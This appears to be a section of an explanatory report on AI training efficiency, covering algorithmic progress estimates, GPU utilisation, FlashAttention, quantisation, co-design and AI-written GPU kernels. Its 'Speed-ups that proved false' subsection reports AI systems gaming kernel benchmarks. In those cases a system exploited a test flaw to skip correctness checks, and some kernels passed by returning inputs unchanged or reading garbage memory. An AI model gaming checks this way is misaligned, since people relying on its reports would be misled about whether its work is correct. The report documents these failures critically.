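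*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) gives the best-known estimate of total progress. It fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to the size, training data, loss and date of 230 models. In this version, model size N and training data D are multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with time, so a newer model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text than it really was. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8× a year and about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

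This method relies on historical records, in which the effects of better recipes and more compute are hard to separate because newer models usually have both. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total about tenfold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their test results rather than their loss. It puts the ability of models and the difficulty of tests on a single scale, so even models that never took the same test can be compared. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

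Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small modern transformers one at a time. Most were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicts a total of 21.7× over an older kind of network, but the measured total was 7.9×. After extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023 and adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, the researchers could account for a gain of 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

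*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a far higher figure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached. The researcher fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level with the least compute, and found that the compute needed fell by 16× to 60× a year.

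The rates differ enough to change the conclusion about old hardware. On the figures used earlier, training GPT-4 took about 95 times as much compute as training GPT-3. The last column shows how long progress at each rate would take to make GPT-3's compute enough to train a model equal to GPT-4.

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Time for a 95-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, GPT-2-sized models | 2019–2026 | 1.6× | 10 years |
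| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 6 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.4 years |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 13 to 20 months |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI includes post-training (the stages after a model has learned to predict text, such as reinforcement learning), which the others mostly leave out. A reasoning model can also match an older one with less training because it uses more compute on each answer, so part of the measured saving is just compute moved from training to inference. Small models may have learned from the outputs of larger ones, whose training isn't counted. And newer developers may have prepared their models for the tests. For these reasons, 60× probably overstates the gain from better recipes, though it may fairly describe how quickly a competitor can catch up.

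Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training text, which would make "algorithmic progress" partly a misnomer. The speedrun can't test this because it holds the text fixed. For GPT-2-sized models, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the yearly gain from 1.6× to about 2.2×.

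Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, training costs have fallen at a rate close to the lower estimates. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026, a fall of about 600×, or 2.5× a year. Cheaper hardware probably accounts for a factor of about 10. The remaining factor of 60 over seven years is about 1.8× a year, which includes gains from better data.

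### Gains that depend on scale

As in chess, how important algorithms appear also depends on the performance level chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that they look unimportant if the target is easy and like almost all that matters if it is hard.

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design for language before 2017, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary of what came before. At a high loss, which both designs could reach with little training, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss it needed 29 times less. At the compute levels of 2017 the gain was about 77 times, because the transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases.

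The gain from Chinchilla's correction of dataset size also grows with scale. Ho's 2024 study estimates it at 1.75× for a model like GPT-2 and 4× for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Together, the move to transformers and this correction account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements, including mixtures of experts, contribute a factor of only about 2.6.

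The total gain since 2012 therefore depends on the compute available. The table shows Gundlach's figures, the middle one from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. It also shows how long a single V100 would need at 30 trillion operations a second.

| Training compute | Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Time on one V100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | about 20× | 6 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | about 155× | 9 hours |
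| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | about 3,360× | 14 years |

The bottom row is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's line would change the result a lot. Researchers might also have found better settings for large LSTMs if they had kept working on them. But the direction of the effect agrees with the speedrun, where small models of fixed size improved by only about 1.6× a year.

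Someone with a few old chips can't expect the gain measured at the frontier, because most of it appears only in large runs. An old data centre is in a better position, since 500 V100s could perform 1.3 × 10²² operations in about ten days. But its owner presumably already trains transformers on a sensible amount of data. The factor of 3,360 is measured against a gigantic LSTM that nobody built, so very little of it remains to be gained.

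The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixtures of experts. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays 2× that of ordinary dense transformers. Estimating what existing hardware could still yield requires the comparison with current models, which historical trends starting from 2012 don't provide.

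MIRI's figures are more encouraging for owners of modest hardware, because they come from models that developers trained with less compute. They mostly cover a later period and include methods that Gundlach's experiments left out. But a developer who catches up can use techniques, data and sometimes outputs from whoever reached that level first. Fast catch-up therefore means that a smaller cluster can soon match last year's best model, but it doesn't show that the cluster could have produced that model first or can produce this year's.

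Scale-dependence also makes the remaining overhang harder to detect. A new design that improves faster with scale might perform no better than a transformer in a small experiment, or even worse, and outperform it only in a run that costs millions of dollars. If such a design exists, the largest clusters have unused capacity, and the companies that own them are the most likely to discover the design.

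## How much of a chip's capacity goes unused, and how is it recovered?

A chip's utilisation is the share of its peak arithmetic rate that it achieves on a given program. Utilisation is usually below 50% in training, and it can fall below 1% when a model writes text for one person. The chip spends much of the lost time waiting for data.

### The roofline model

A chip can't calculate faster than its arithmetic units allow, or faster than its memory supplies numbers to them. The roofline model combines the two limits:

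highest possible speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte means the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. On a graph, the limit on the program's speed rises with this number and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof.

Nvidia's B200, a recent data-centre GPU, can perform 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and its memory moves about 8 trillion bytes a second, or roughly one byte for every 281 operations. A program that performs fewer than 281 operations per byte moved will leave some of the arithmetic units idle, no matter how well it is written.

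A matrix of GPT-3's width has 12,288 × 12,288 parameters, here stored at two bytes each. In training, the chip might multiply it by the numbers for 8,192 tokens at once, but when the model writes for a single user, the chip multiplies it by the numbers for only one token.

| | Training, 8,192 tokens | Writing for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2.5 trillion | 302 million |
| Bytes moved | 705 million | 302 million |
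| Operations per byte | about 3,500 | 1 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 1,100 microseconds | 0.13 microseconds |
| Time to move the data | 88 microseconds | 38 microseconds |
| Highest possible utilisation | 100% | 0.36% |

In training, the chip uses a parameter 8,192 times each time it reads it, so the data can arrive well before the arithmetic units need it. When the chip serves only one user, the arithmetic units spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data, as they did with GPT-3 on V100s, so a faster multiplication program would make no difference.

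Peak arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth, rising 18-fold between the V100 and the B200 while bandwidth rose about ninefold. The V100 needed only 139 operations per byte to stay busy, and a program that does just that many leaves about half of a B200's arithmetic capacity idle. Batching raises the number of operations per byte, but the memory that each user's text takes up limits the batch size.

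### Utilisation in published training runs

In their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM, Google researchers proposed the usual measure of how much of a chip's capacity is used. It divides the number of operations the model requires, roughly six per active parameter for each training token, by the number the chips could have done in the same time. Operations that a program repeats to save memory don't count.

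| Model | Year | Chip | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | V100 | 21% |
| Gopher | 2021 | Google TPU v3 | 33% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 2024 | H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | H800 | about 35% |
| Beam | 2026 | B300 | 21% |

The PaLM paper gives the first three figures and Meta reported the fourth. GPT-3's 21% works out at about 27 trillion operations a second, close to the 30 trillion that Jones assumed. The DeepSeek figure is calculated from the 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.7 million GPU-hours that the company reported. It uses the chip's 16-bit peak, although DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Against the 8-bit peak, utilisation would be 17%.

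The last row comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes what is apparently a mixture of experts. The 21% figure is for steady training. The average over the whole run was 18%, because the program runs slowly for a while after each restart. Restarts therefore reduced the run's useful work by about a seventh.

Utilisation has not risen steadily since 2020, partly because developers have to divide large models among many chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) calculates that training the 405-billion-parameter Llama takes about 12,900 gigabytes of memory, only 810 of them for the parameters. The rest holds intermediate results and the optimiser's records. A B200 has about 180 gigabytes, so training needs at least 72 chips, which must exchange data at every step. Enlarging a dense model increases arithmetic and communication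 in about the same proportion, but adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model increases memory and communication without increasing the arithmetic per token.

Better scheduling can recover some of this unused capacity. *Piper* (2026) describes a training system for mixtures of experts that achieved 2 to 3.6 times the utilisation of an earlier system, X-MoE. But each GPU did 27% less useful work when the system ran on 1,024 GPUs instead of 64, with a proportionally larger model.

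If the model and its number format stay the same, software alone can at most bring a run up to 100% of the chip's peak speed. A run at 40% could become at most 2.5 times faster, and one at 21% at most 4.8 times. The practical limits are lower, because even the best programs for a single step on a single chip reach only about 70–85% of peak. If a whole training run could somehow reach 75%, these two runs would become 1.9 and 3.6 times faster.

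A mixture-of-experts model trained at 20% utilisation can still be better for the money than a dense network trained at 45%, so low utilisation doesn't necessarily mean that the developer chose badly.

### FlashAttention

The obvious way to program attention moves far more data than necessary. A GPU runs a model as a series of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation. In the obvious version, one kernel computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the full table to memory. A second reads the table, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and writes those back. A third reads the weights and uses them to average the tokens' values.

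For a text of 32,768 tokens, one attention head's table has about 1.1 billion entries and takes up 2.1 gigabytes, while the head's final output takes up 8 megabytes. Writing and reading both tables would take a B200 about 1.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.24 milliseconds for the matrix multiplications.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, never writes these tables to main memory. It works through the text in blocks small enough for the fast memory on the chip itself. The difficulty is that each weight depends on all the scores, including those in blocks that the program hasn't reached yet. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) sets out the solution, which keeps three running figures for each token: the highest score so far, a total of the weights, and a weighted total of the values. For each block, the kernel does the following:

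1. It computes the block's scores and updates the highest score.
2. If the highest score has risen, it multiplies both totals by exp(old highest − new highest).
3. It gives each score s a weight of exp(s − highest) and adds the block's weights and weighted values to the totals.

After the last block, the kernel divides the weighted total by the total of the weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and values of 10, 20 and 30, and the first block contains only the first two. The highest score is 2, so the weights are 0.368 and 1. The weights add up to 1.368 and the weighted values to 23.68. The next block raises the highest score to 3, so the kernel multiplies both totals by 0.368, giving 0.503 and 8.71. It then adds a weight of 1 and a weighted value of 30. The answer is 38.71 ÷ 1.503, or 25.75, the same result as processing all three scores at once. The method reorders the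 arithmetic without approximating it, so the model's output stays the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

| Version | Main change | Chip | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Keeps the tables out of main memory | A100 | 2–3 times standard PyTorch |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Splits a long text among more of the chip's processors | A100 | 50–73% of peak |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Moves data while calculating | H100 | 75% or 85% of peak |
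| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Relieves the units that compute exponentials | B200 | 71% of peak |

The comparison with PyTorch, the library in which most researchers write neural networks, comes from *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). The range for FlashAttention-2 comes from *AutoKernel* (2026), which gives FlashAttention-3's top speed as 840 trillion operations a second, but the software company Modular gives it as 740 trillion.

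The share of peak fell in the latest version because Nvidia doubled the speed of the matrix units between the H100 and the B200 but left the exponential units alone. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, a B200 takes 1,024 clock cycles for the matrix multiplications and another 1,024 for the exponentials. An H100 would take twice as many cycles for the multiplications and the same number for the exponentials. An old kernel would leave the B200's matrix units idle while it computed exponentials. FlashAttention-4 calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on the chip's general-purpose units, skips unnecessary rescaling, and alternates between two blocks so that the matrix units process one while it computes exponentials for the other. It runs up to 1.3 times as fast as the kernel in cuDNN, Nvidia's own library.

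Stashuk, Yu and Shah report a further average gain of 7.3% over 24 test cases in a September 2026 draft, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, although one of the four kinds of test became 1.5% slower. Since the large gain of 2022, most of the work has gone into keeping up with new hardware. The papers on versions 3 and 4 of FlashAttention each appeared about two years after Nvidia announced the chip that version was designed for. Every new chip therefore starts with some capacity that existing programs can't use, and programmers recover it over the following years.

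### Speculative decoding

When a model serves only a few users at once, speculative decoding can use the chip's idle arithmetic units. A small model drafts the next few tokens one at a time, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. This takes barely longer than generating one token, because the chip has to read the large model's parameters only once either way.

The program compares the large model's probability for each drafted token, p, with the small model's, q. It accepts the token with a probability of p/q, or always if p is larger. If the small model gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.3, the program keeps it half the time, so the token appears with the large model's probability of 0.3. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability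 than the large model did. The finished text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone.

Suppose the program accepts each drafted token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft has k tokens. Every pass yields one token from the large model, plus the accepted part of the draft, so the expected number is

1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a).

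If the draft model proposes four tokens per round (k = 4) and the acceptance rate is 80% (a = 0.8), each pass of the large model yields 3.36 tokens on average. If drafting one token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, each round takes 1.2 times as long as a normal pass, so the text appears 2.8 times faster. With an acceptance rate of 50%, it appears only 1.6 times faster.

Speculative decoding raises total output only when a chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. At a batch size of 281, a B200's arithmetic units are already fully busy, so checking five positions per user takes five times as long but yields only 3.36 times as many tokens, and total output would fall by about a third. Speculative decoding therefore gives a few users faster answers but adds few extra copies to a cluster that already runs large batches.

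It also works less well for a mixture-of-experts model that is serving few users. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five tokens routed independently would use about 29 routed experts in each layer, compared with 6 for a single token, so the chip would read almost five times as many expert parameters. The loss is smaller if neighbouring tokens tend to be routed to the same experts.

### Amdahl's law

A kernel accounts for only part of a program's running time. If a change makes a fraction f of the running time s times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole program as

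1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s).

If the part of a program that takes 30% of its running time becomes ten times faster, the whole program becomes 1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times faster. Even if that part took no time, the program would be only 1.43 times faster.

*ScaleFold* (2024) breaks down the time spent training AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Attention took 34%, updating the parameters took 15%, and a step that keeps numbers in a workable range took 14%. Training would have been 1.5 times faster if attention had taken no time, and 2.7 times faster if all three had taken no time, though eliminating them entirely is impossible.

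Making one kernel much faster can shorten a model's total training time only slightly. Google's AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it made an important matrix-multiplication kernel for the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much time this would save for a whole model.

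An algorithm that needs fewer operations can speed up a computation beyond the limit set by utilisation. The *AlphaEvolve* paper reports a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49. The new method would save 2% of the multiplications, though any extra additions would offset some of that saving.

### Kernels written by AI

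The size of a speed-up depends mostly on how slow the original program was. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) tested language models on a modified version of KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a model must write a faster replacement for a PyTorch program. METR's software let OpenAI's o3-mini make 300 attempts at each task, building on the better ones. The average speed-up was 1.81 times, or 2.01 times when counting the best result from any model, and the largest was 30 times.

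The starting programs were simple, untuned PyTorch code. Every task ran on a single GPU, so none involved communication between chips, which takes up much of the time in large runs. METR's agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new requirements. METR guessed that leading laboratories spend about five engineer-years making each new architecture run efficiently, roughly 100,000 times the resources its agents used.

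Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gives its Claude models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. The company ran the test itself, on its own models, and warns in a footnote against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up.

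The utilisation cap explains the warning. If the finished code does the same arithmetic in the same number format, it can't exceed 100% of peak, so code that became 52 times faster must have started at 1.9% or less. A production run at 40% can become at most 2.5 times faster. It is also split among thousands of chips, and by Amdahl's law the overall gain is limited because a faster kernel doesn't reduce the time they spend exchanging data or restarting. The test is much better evidence about programming ability than about hardware. On the same task, AI systems went from slightly worse than a skilled person given a day to far better within a year.

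### Speed-ups that proved false

Some of the most impressive claims were wrong. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the results. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted the system had exploited a memory flaw in the test program to avoid some of the correctness checks.

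*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found an apparent speed-up of 374 times on a task that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all positive, so the kernel passed by returning any input of the test's size unchanged. The start-up Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes one of the company's own kernels that appeared to be 104 times faster but was reading garbage from memory.

Such kernels get through because the usual check runs only a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts approximately correct answers. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied stricter checks and rejected 1,487 kernels that KernelBench's original check had accepted. One seemed four times faster because it reused the same memory for every answer, so each call overwrote the previous call's result.

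A correct kernel can also be slow. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) cites a test of 176 tasks in which 46.6% of the correct kernels were slower than plain PyTorch. The paper itself criticizes earlier studies for measuring the quality of kernels but not how much of a real model's running time they could affect.

### AI systems against expert code

Comparisons with code that experts have already tuned give a better idea of how much capacity remains. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 spend seven days improving attention code for the B200. It explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The last was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's library, and reached 74% of the chip's peak. The agent adapted it to grouped-query attention in another 30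 minutes. The researchers work at Nvidia, but they measured speed with FlashAttention-4's own timing program. FlashAttention-4 already reached 71% of peak at its best, so the largest possible speedup was a factor of about 1.4.

In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose agent little more than a goal and compared the kernels it wrote with those in the best open libraries. The agent mostly used Claude Fable 5.1. Its kernels were faster for 8 of 10 operations. The largest average speedup was 2.34 times, for a newer alternative to standard attention. The agent's kernel ran at only 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4's forward pass, which experts had tuned for months.

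Results also vary with the task and the budget. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), $800 of model use produced kernels for DeepSeek's form of attention that ran at about 0.7 times the speed of a production library. The same system sped up an already optimised kernel for sorting data into clusters by a factor of 1.71.

Part of a measured gain may disappear in real use, because each kernel in the main *JustGoal* comparison handled inputs of only one size, while a service receives texts of many lengths in constantly changing batches. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) tested an AI-written attention kernel for Nvidia's H100 generation more broadly, and the kernel beat Nvidia's library in 111 of 145 cases. Several of the decisive improvements were outside the main calculation, including the removal of a data transfer that took 38 microseconds on every call.

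AI-written kernels probably recover the most capacity for people who can't afford a kernel engineer. METR estimated that optimising a program with o3-mini paid for itself if the program would otherwise run for more than 27 hours on one H100, whereas an expert often costs thousands of dollars per kernel. A small research group with untuned code might use AI-written kernels to double the code's speed within days, on chips it already has. A leading laboratory would gain mainly on new operations that its engineers haven't tuned.

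## What is gained by designing models and chips for each other?

Better programs can at most bring a chip up to its peak speed. To raise the peak, engineers have to change the chip or the number format it uses. Developers can then build models that suit the new hardware. Designing models and hardware together is called co-design.

A general-purpose processor uses much of its area and energy for things other than arithmetic. It has to fetch and decode each instruction, predict which instructions will come next, and move numbers between memory and the arithmetic units, because its designers couldn't know which programs it would run. A chip that only multiplies matrices can avoid most of this work, because one instruction can start millions of multiplications in a fixed order.

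### Google's first TPU

Google considered specialised chips in 2006 but decided that the few programs that could use them would run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 it calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its data centres would have to double in size to run the speech-recognition networks. Its engineers then designed, built and installed the first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) in 15 months, as Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) recount in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

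The TPU's main part is a grid of 256 × 256 units that each multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a running total. The parameters stay in the grid while the inputs pass from one unit to the next, so the chip uses each input it reads in 256 multiplications. This saves a lot of energy, because reading from a large on-chip memory takes much more energy than the arithmetic. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

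Google's TPU could perform 92 trillion operations a second, compared with about 2.6 trillion for the Intel processor and 2.8 trillion for the Nvidia GPU that Google was using at the time. On six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as those chips and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

Google was measuring its own chip, and the conditions didn't favour the GPU. Users needed answers quickly, so the GPU couldn't process large batches, and Google had switched off the GPU's faster mode to limit heat. Part of the TPU's advantage also came from using 8-bit numbers, since an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and area of a 16-bit floating-point one. Nvidia has since added matrix units and 8-bit arithmetic to its GPUs, so we shouldn't expect a new specialised chip to gain the same factor again.

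### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Quantisation rounds a model's numbers to the nearest value on a short list. For the 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the list is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Before rounding, a program divides each small block of numbers by a shared scale so that the largest becomes 6.

Suppose a block contains the parameters 0.12, −0.46, 0.03 and 1.20. The scale is 1.20 ÷ 6, or 0.2.

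| Parameter | Divided by 0.2 | Nearest 4-bit value | Restored parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| −0.46 | −2.3 | −2 | −0.40 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 6 | 6 | 1.20 |

If the block also contained the number 12, the scale would rise to 2. The first three parameters would all become 0, and the fourth would become 1.0. Such an outlier affects fewer numbers when blocks are small. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, compares two 4-bit formats. MXFP4 has blocks of 32 numbers, and its scale has to be a power of two. In the example it would use 0.25, which would turn 1.20 into 1.0. NVFP4 has blocks of 16 and a more precise 8-bit scale, so it needs 4.5 bits per number, including the scale.

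At 4.5 bits each, GPT-3's parameters would take up 98 gigabytes instead of 350. The eleven V100s from the earlier example, which had no room for the cache of even one full-length text, could then hold 26 such caches. They could also generate a short text for one user up to 3.6 times as fast, because they would read that much less data for every token.

The V100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, but this matters little when memory is the bottleneck. As the blogger djellalmohamedaniss explains, common programs for 4-bit models load the 4-bit numbers and unpack them to 16 bits just before multiplying. This reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, and the unpacking takes some time and energy.

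Researchers disagree about how few bits per parameter a model needs. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) cites several studies that found little or no loss of accuracy with one or two bits, if the developers allowed for the rounding during training. Another study found substantial losses below 6 bits. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to the tests used, because the most optimistic studies mainly measured how well the models predict text. A model can still predict text well when it has become worse at solving problems, as the pruned Llama models described earlier showed.

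### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Rounding is riskier in training, where small errors can add up over very many updates. If a program always rounded 2.3 down to 2, it would push the parameters in the same wrong direction every time. With stochastic rounding, it has a 70% chance of picking 2 and a 30% chance of picking 3, so the average is 2.3.

Nvidia's method for 4-bit training also spreads outliers across their neighbours with a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with their sums and differences. For example, 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which is much easier to store with a shared scale. The program transforms both matrices in a multiplication, so the two transforms cancel out and the product stays the same.

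The company trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with this method and trained another in 8 bits for comparison. The table shows some of their test scores.

| Test | 8-bit training | 4-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 83.3 | 81.5 |
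| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.9 | 57.4 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.1 | 55.9 |

The 4-bit model did slightly worse at programming, which Nvidia's researchers suspect is noise. Its loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods and came closer to matching 16-bit training. After a trillion tokens, the loss was still about 1.2% higher than with 16-bit training for a dense 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. The last 15% of the layers had to stay in 16 bits. With every layer of the dense model in 4 bits, training went well for 300 billion tokens and then broke down. Short tests also gave misleading comparisons between methods, since weaker ones often looked better at first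 and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. A laboratory therefore can't rely on short, cheap tests to find out whether a new format is safe for its largest run.

A 0.8% gap in loss may still matter, because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. By the Chinchilla formula, which includes an unavoidable loss of 1.69, training Chinchilla with a third less compute would raise its loss by about 0.8%. This is only a rough guide, because the newer models have different designs and training text.

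Training also speeds up less than matrix multiplication does. At peak, Nvidia's GB200 chips multiply matrices four times as fast in 4 bits as in 16, and its GB300 chips six times as fast. But Nvidia didn't report how long the training run took. Suppose 80% of a 16-bit run is spent on multiplications that could use 4 bits, and 16% of those stay in 16 bits, as in Nvidia's model. By Amdahl's law, the GB200 would finish about twice as fast and the GB300 2.3 times as fast. If the 4-bit model then needs 50% more training to reach the same loss, the GB200's speed-up falls to about 1.35 times. Nvidia found that switching to 16 bits near the end of training closes much of the gap in loss, so the GB200's real speed-up is probably between 1.35 and 2 times.

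### DeepSeek-V3 and the limits of its chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between GPUs in the same server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) explain which features of the model follow from the limits of this hardware.

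The most direct example is how V3 routes tokens to experts. The model has 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over eight servers, and each token goes to eight experts. A GPU could send about 160 gigabytes a second to others in its server but only about 40 to other servers. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster links then pass it on to the right GPUs. Eight experts chosen at random would be on about 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts this traffic by roughly a quarter or more. The drawback is that the router sometimes has to skip a higher-scoring expert.

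DeepSeek also avoided splitting single matrices across GPUs during training, because that depends on the links that Nvidia had slowed. The compressed key-value cache described earlier takes up 70 kilobytes of memory per token, compared with 516 for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama.

DeepSeek trained mostly in 8 bits to get more arithmetic out of the chips. Nvidia's software had supported this for some time, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier open large model that had used it. In tests on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25% compared with 16-bit. But the H800's matrix units drop some digits when they add up many products, and they can't apply a separate scale to each block of numbers, so the program had to keep sending partial results to the chip's slower general-purpose units.

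Moving data between GPUs took up to 20 of the H800's 132 processors, which left fewer for the model itself. In one test on all 2,048 chips, each GPU did 385 trillion useful operations a second, or 39% of its 16-bit peak. This is about what Meta achieved in 16 bits with Llama 3. The 8-bit arithmetic probably made up for the extra communication that a mixture of experts needs, but it didn't make the cluster twice as fast as a well-run 16-bit one.

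DeepSeek designed a number format based on logarithms that was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats with the same number of bits. It wanted to use the format for data travelling between GPUs, but left it out because converting the numbers on those chips could have added 50–100% to the communication time.

Most of their requests for future chips come from these problems. They want more precise addition in the matrix units, built-in support for block scales, circuits that compress data on its way through the network, and a separate processor for communication. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support block scales. The researchers also want faster links. They calculate that V3 could write at most 67 tokens a second for one user over the network they had. In a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs with links of 900 gigabytes a second, the limit would be about 1,200. Judging by these theoretical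 limits, a clever design can only partly make up for a slow network.

Nobody has published a comparison between V3 and a version designed without regard to its chips, so there is no overall figure for the gain from co-design.

### From transformer chips to a model in silicon

Chip designers can choose how much of a model to build into the hardware. A transformer-only chip, such as the one that the start-up Etched announced in 2024, has the kind of calculation built in but loads the parameters from memory like a GPU. It needs fewer control circuits, which helps when arithmetic is the bottleneck. When it serves a single user, memory speed still limits how fast it runs.

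Chips that keep all the parameters in on-chip memory avoid most of that wait. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second from memory and has to read all the parameters for each token, so it can't generate more than 300 tokens a second for one user. Cerebras makes a chip 57 times the area of an H100, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside its arithmetic units. In *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024), the programmer Simon Willison reports getting 1,833 tokens a second with the same model, close to the 1,800 Cerebras claimed. The company claimed 450 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and so has to be spread over several chips.

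The Canadian start-up Taalas goes furthest, building the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B into the circuits of its HC1 chip, announced in February 2026. *Ankhdjet* (2026), a paper about an open-source tool for designing such chips, explains that if the parameters never change, a factory can make them part of the chip, which then doesn't have to fetch them from memory for every token. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 has a small ordinary memory for the key-value cache and any adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that adjust the model's behaviour.

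| Chip | What it can run | Tokens a second for one user, Llama 3.1 8B | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Almost any model | about 230 | Nvidia, by Taalas's account |
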